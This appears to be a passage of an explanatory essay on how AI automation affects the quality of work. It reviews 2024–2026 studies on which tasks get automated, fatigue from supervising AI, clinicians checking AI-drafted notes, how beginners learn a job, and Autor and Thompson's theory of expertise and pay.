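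Most workers seem to want something like the good case, but it is less clear that they are getting it. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with use of Anthropic's Claude in December 2024 and January 2025, and found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Those occupations may employ few people, and early users of one chatbot weren't typical workers. But the finding fits later American evidence that insurance claims clerks and data entry workers use AI much less than its abilities would suggest.

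Developers also put a lot of effort into tasks that workers would rather keep. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, and 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examines a set of tests that researchers use to compare language models. Only 6% of the tests' weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant, while 27–29% fell on valuable activities where they wanted little or no AI. If developers try to raise their scores on such tests, models may improve fastest at work that people would rather do themselves.

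The most direct evidence that the remaining work could be more tedious comes from *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used an index built from patents to compare computer-based tasks that AI is likely to affect with tasks it is less likely to affect. The tasks AI is likely to affect scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, while the others relied more on relationships and meeting people in person.

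This is a reason for concern, but not strong evidence that AI is making jobs worse. Patents show what AI might do, and a model that helps an art director sketch a layout may leave the enjoyable decisions to the art director. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate most of the tasks by imitating workers. When they used only people's own ratings, six of the seven differences between the groups remained, all except the one for creativity. Still, the South Korean survey raises the same concern, since AI cut time on data analysis and problem-solving more than on any other task.

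*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. The developers reported spending less effort on repetitive code and more on supervising what AI wrote.

In December 2025, the Boston Fed asked a broader group of Americans whether they focused on more challenging tasks while AI handled easier ones, and whether they relied more on AI's suggestions than on their own thinking. Workers who felt AI had made them much more productive tended to hand over more of their work to it. But they made up 6% of workers with some experience of AI, while 47% strongly disagreed that it had made them more productive.

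The survey included no question about whether people liked the harder tasks. For the clerk, "more challenging" could mean an interesting dispute or an angry caller.

People in different jobs also expect different things from AI. In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), six of eight IT workers thought their work would become more stimulating because AI would do the monotonous parts. Four service workers expected to be less engaged, with routine tasks becoming "even more boring". These are only predictions from a few people, but they make sense, because a programmer who hands over dull code has harder problems to move on to, while a shop assistant may have only more of the same routine.

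### Reading forms instead of filling them in

A model can replace one tedious task with another. A clerk who used to type forms all morning may now spend part of the morning looking for occasional mistakes in forms that a model has typed.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors had to read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant each week and comment on the assistant's answers. Even at this light load, they found the work repetitive. They also had little contact with the students and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference.

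The researchers then changed the software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and they had some reason to, since the researchers used their comments to update the assistant only once.

People responsible for the result may find checking stressful as well as dull. One software worker interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) had to read the AI's output line by line and said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI."

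However, checking only has to be less unpleasant in total than the work it replaces. The insurance clerk swaps seven hours of forms for two hours of instructing and checking. Even if she hated those two hours and rated them 0, her week would improve as long as she rated the five saved hours above 2.8. She can also see whether a customer gets paid after she corrects a claim, whereas the tutors couldn't see what came of their comments. The objection is much stronger where checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, as it can with difficult code.

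Doctors' notes are a good test because writing them is tedious and mistakes can harm patients. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combines results from 21 studies. AI that drafts clinical notes was generally associated with less mental strain and burnout. Results were mixed for AI that interprets medical images or issues alerts, and some of these systems added to clinicians' workload. None of the studies measured the effort of checking the AI's work separately. But clinicians who rated their overall workload presumably counted the checking, so the relief from writing notes probably outweighed the effort of checking them.

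Some of the relief may come from not checking everything. Health professionals surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they read an average of 70% of AI drafts line by line, although 64% of the professionals had found an error that mattered clinically. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, people who regularly used AI for their notes had about the same paperwork burden and emotional exhaustion as those who didn't, though the estimates were imprecise. If hospitals required clinicians to check every draft in full, clinicians might lose part of the benefit.

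### A day with no easy hours

Copying a policy number takes little thought, and some people may use such tasks to rest between difficult ones. If AI does all the easy work, the clerk could spend the whole day on disputes and go home exhausted.

Several studies in 2026 found that people tire when they supervise AI. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. People whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Julie Bedard of BCG said that people got a lot more done but felt "like there were too many decisions to make".

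The researchers call the extreme form "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced it. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the share at 26% in marketing and 18% in software development, but about 9% among managers and leaders.

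The survey can't show that AI caused the fatigue. Employers may give the most work overseeing AI to people who already have demanding jobs, and those people would probably be tired anyway. BCG advises companies on how to introduce AI, so it benefits if companies think they need help with this.

In an experiment reported in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read short programs, sometimes with help from Google's Gemini. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button each time they felt it. People react more slowly when their minds are busy, so the delay measures mental load without relying on the students' own sense of how hard they are working.

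The students' reactions were 11.2% slower when they could use AI, and still 6.9% slower in a quiz straight afterwards, when nobody could use it. Yet they rated the work as no more demanding with AI than without it. METR's programmers misjudged how much time AI saved them, and people may also misjudge how much effort it takes to use.

But half of these students rarely or never used language models, and they had only a few minutes with each program. Someone who has used AI every day for a year may find it much less distracting. The experiment also measured the combined load of reading code and consulting a chatbot, not how tired people are after a day without easy tasks.

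A task doesn't necessarily feel easier when AI does more of it. In an experiment in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), AI improved the quality of people's preparation but didn't reduce the effort they felt. They felt the most effort with the version that filled in material for them in advance. Programmers may have a similar experience when an agent gives them finished code. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes them making more small decisions per task and choosing between alternatives that all look correct at first.

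The evidence over longer periods is more reassuring. Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion in the context of workplace AI use*, surveyed Finnish workers three times, starting with 2,109 people in the autumn of 2024. Workers who used AI often were no more exhausted by their work than others, but those who tended to compare themselves with other people were. However, frequent use doesn't necessarily involve heavy supervision, and few Finnish workers would have been managing several agents in 2024.

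The BCG survey also contains evidence in favour of using AI to replace routine tasks. Burnout scores were 15% lower among people who did this, but their mental fatigue was no lower, according to Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry*. Both can be true because burnout builds up over months of draining work, while mental fatigue can follow a single afternoon of hard thinking. A clerk with fewer forms to fill in might like her job more but be just as tired at the end of the day.

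None of these studies directly tests whether people miss their easy tasks. If they do, a walk or an earlier finish would give them a better rest than filling in forms. The programmer Steve Yegge recommends working with AI agents for no more than four or five hours a day, according to O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*. That is one person's advice, but if harder work does tire people sooner, the case for giving them some of the saved time as time off is stronger. Replacing the easy tasks with more decisions would be worst for staff and might lead to more mistakes.

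### How beginners learn the job

A new insurance clerk who fills in several hundred forms learns what an ordinary claim looks like. Later she may notice that a repair bill is oddly high for a small dent, or that a customer has reported the same leak before. If a model fills in the forms from her first day, she may start handling disputed claims without that experience, and she would also be worse at checking the model's work.

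Askitas warns that AI might break the "developmental ladders" by which people become experts. This is an argument rather than a finding, and testing it will take years because today's beginners need time to become senior staff. But it is plausible, particularly in work where people learn by example and can't write down everything they know.

In White and colleagues' experiment, some students skimmed the code when they had AI, or read the AI's explanation instead. They understood the programs about as well as they did without AI, but most quiz scores were close to the maximum, so the quiz could hardly have detected a difference. It also couldn't show whether someone who skims for three years becomes a good programmer.

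AI can also teach. Less experienced customer-support agents gained the most from an AI assistant, which showed them a good reply to each problem as it came up. Some routine work teaches little anyway, since a clerk learns nothing new from writing the same letter about a missing receipt for the thirtieth time.

An employer could also keep some routine work for training. If a trainee did a fifth of her forms and letters by hand and used the model for the rest, her net saving would fall from five hours a week to about four. Losing that hour is a small sacrifice for a clerk who can recognise a bad claim. But the employer loses the time now, and a rival can hire her once she has learned the job. If employers all hope to recruit experienced staff from each other, they may train too few.

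A bigger danger for beginners is that nobody will hire them. Trainees used to do useful work for their employers while they learned, and models now do much of that work well.

### Fewer experts or cheaper workers

Automation also changes who can do a job and what it pays. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on whether automation removes the simpler tasks in an occupation or the ones that need the most training.

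They assume that each worker has to do all the tasks left in the job. Someone who can't do the hardest one can't enter the occupation, which limits the number of qualified people and keeps their pay high. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining staff spend more time on work that few people can do, so their pay rises but fewer people qualify. If it takes over the expert tasks, people with less training can enter, so employment rises and pay falls.

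Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping, and their remaining work involved more problem-solving. Inventory clerks often lost the more skilled part of their job and were left with counting, weighing and stocking.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
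|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number nearly tripled.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations by comparing the tasks listed in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They judged how expert each task was from its wording, on the principle that specialised work needs rarer words. Employment and pay both tended to rise in occupations that gained tasks, an effect separate from that of expertise.

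The wage results don't necessarily mean that individual clerks got a raise. If the least skilled accounting clerks left, average pay would rise even if everyone who stayed earned the same as before. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible reason for the lost jobs: faster clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. That seems quite likely, since a company needs only one set of accounts.

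If the theory applies to language models, AI that took over the insurance clerk's forms would leave her with more interesting work, and she could probably earn more, provided she kept her job. A school-leaver who might once have started on the forms would find it harder to get this kind of job. If AI instead took over the disputed claims, more people could do the clerk's job, but it would be duller and pay less.

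Interesting work and expert work aren't always the same. A clerk may enjoy talking with customers, which takes little formal training, and a tax specialist may be bored by rules that took years to learn. AI could therefore make a job more pleasant and worse paid, or the reverse.

Language models also differ from the computers of 1980–2018 in needing experts to check their work, which could limit the fall in pay. Nobody needs to check a spreadsheet's addition, so once computers did the sums, employers no longer needed people who were good at them. But a model that drafts a decision on a disputed claim can make mistakes that only an experienced clerk would notice. As long as that is true, the clerk's employer still has to pay for her expertise, even if she spends most of the day reading decisions she would rather make herself.
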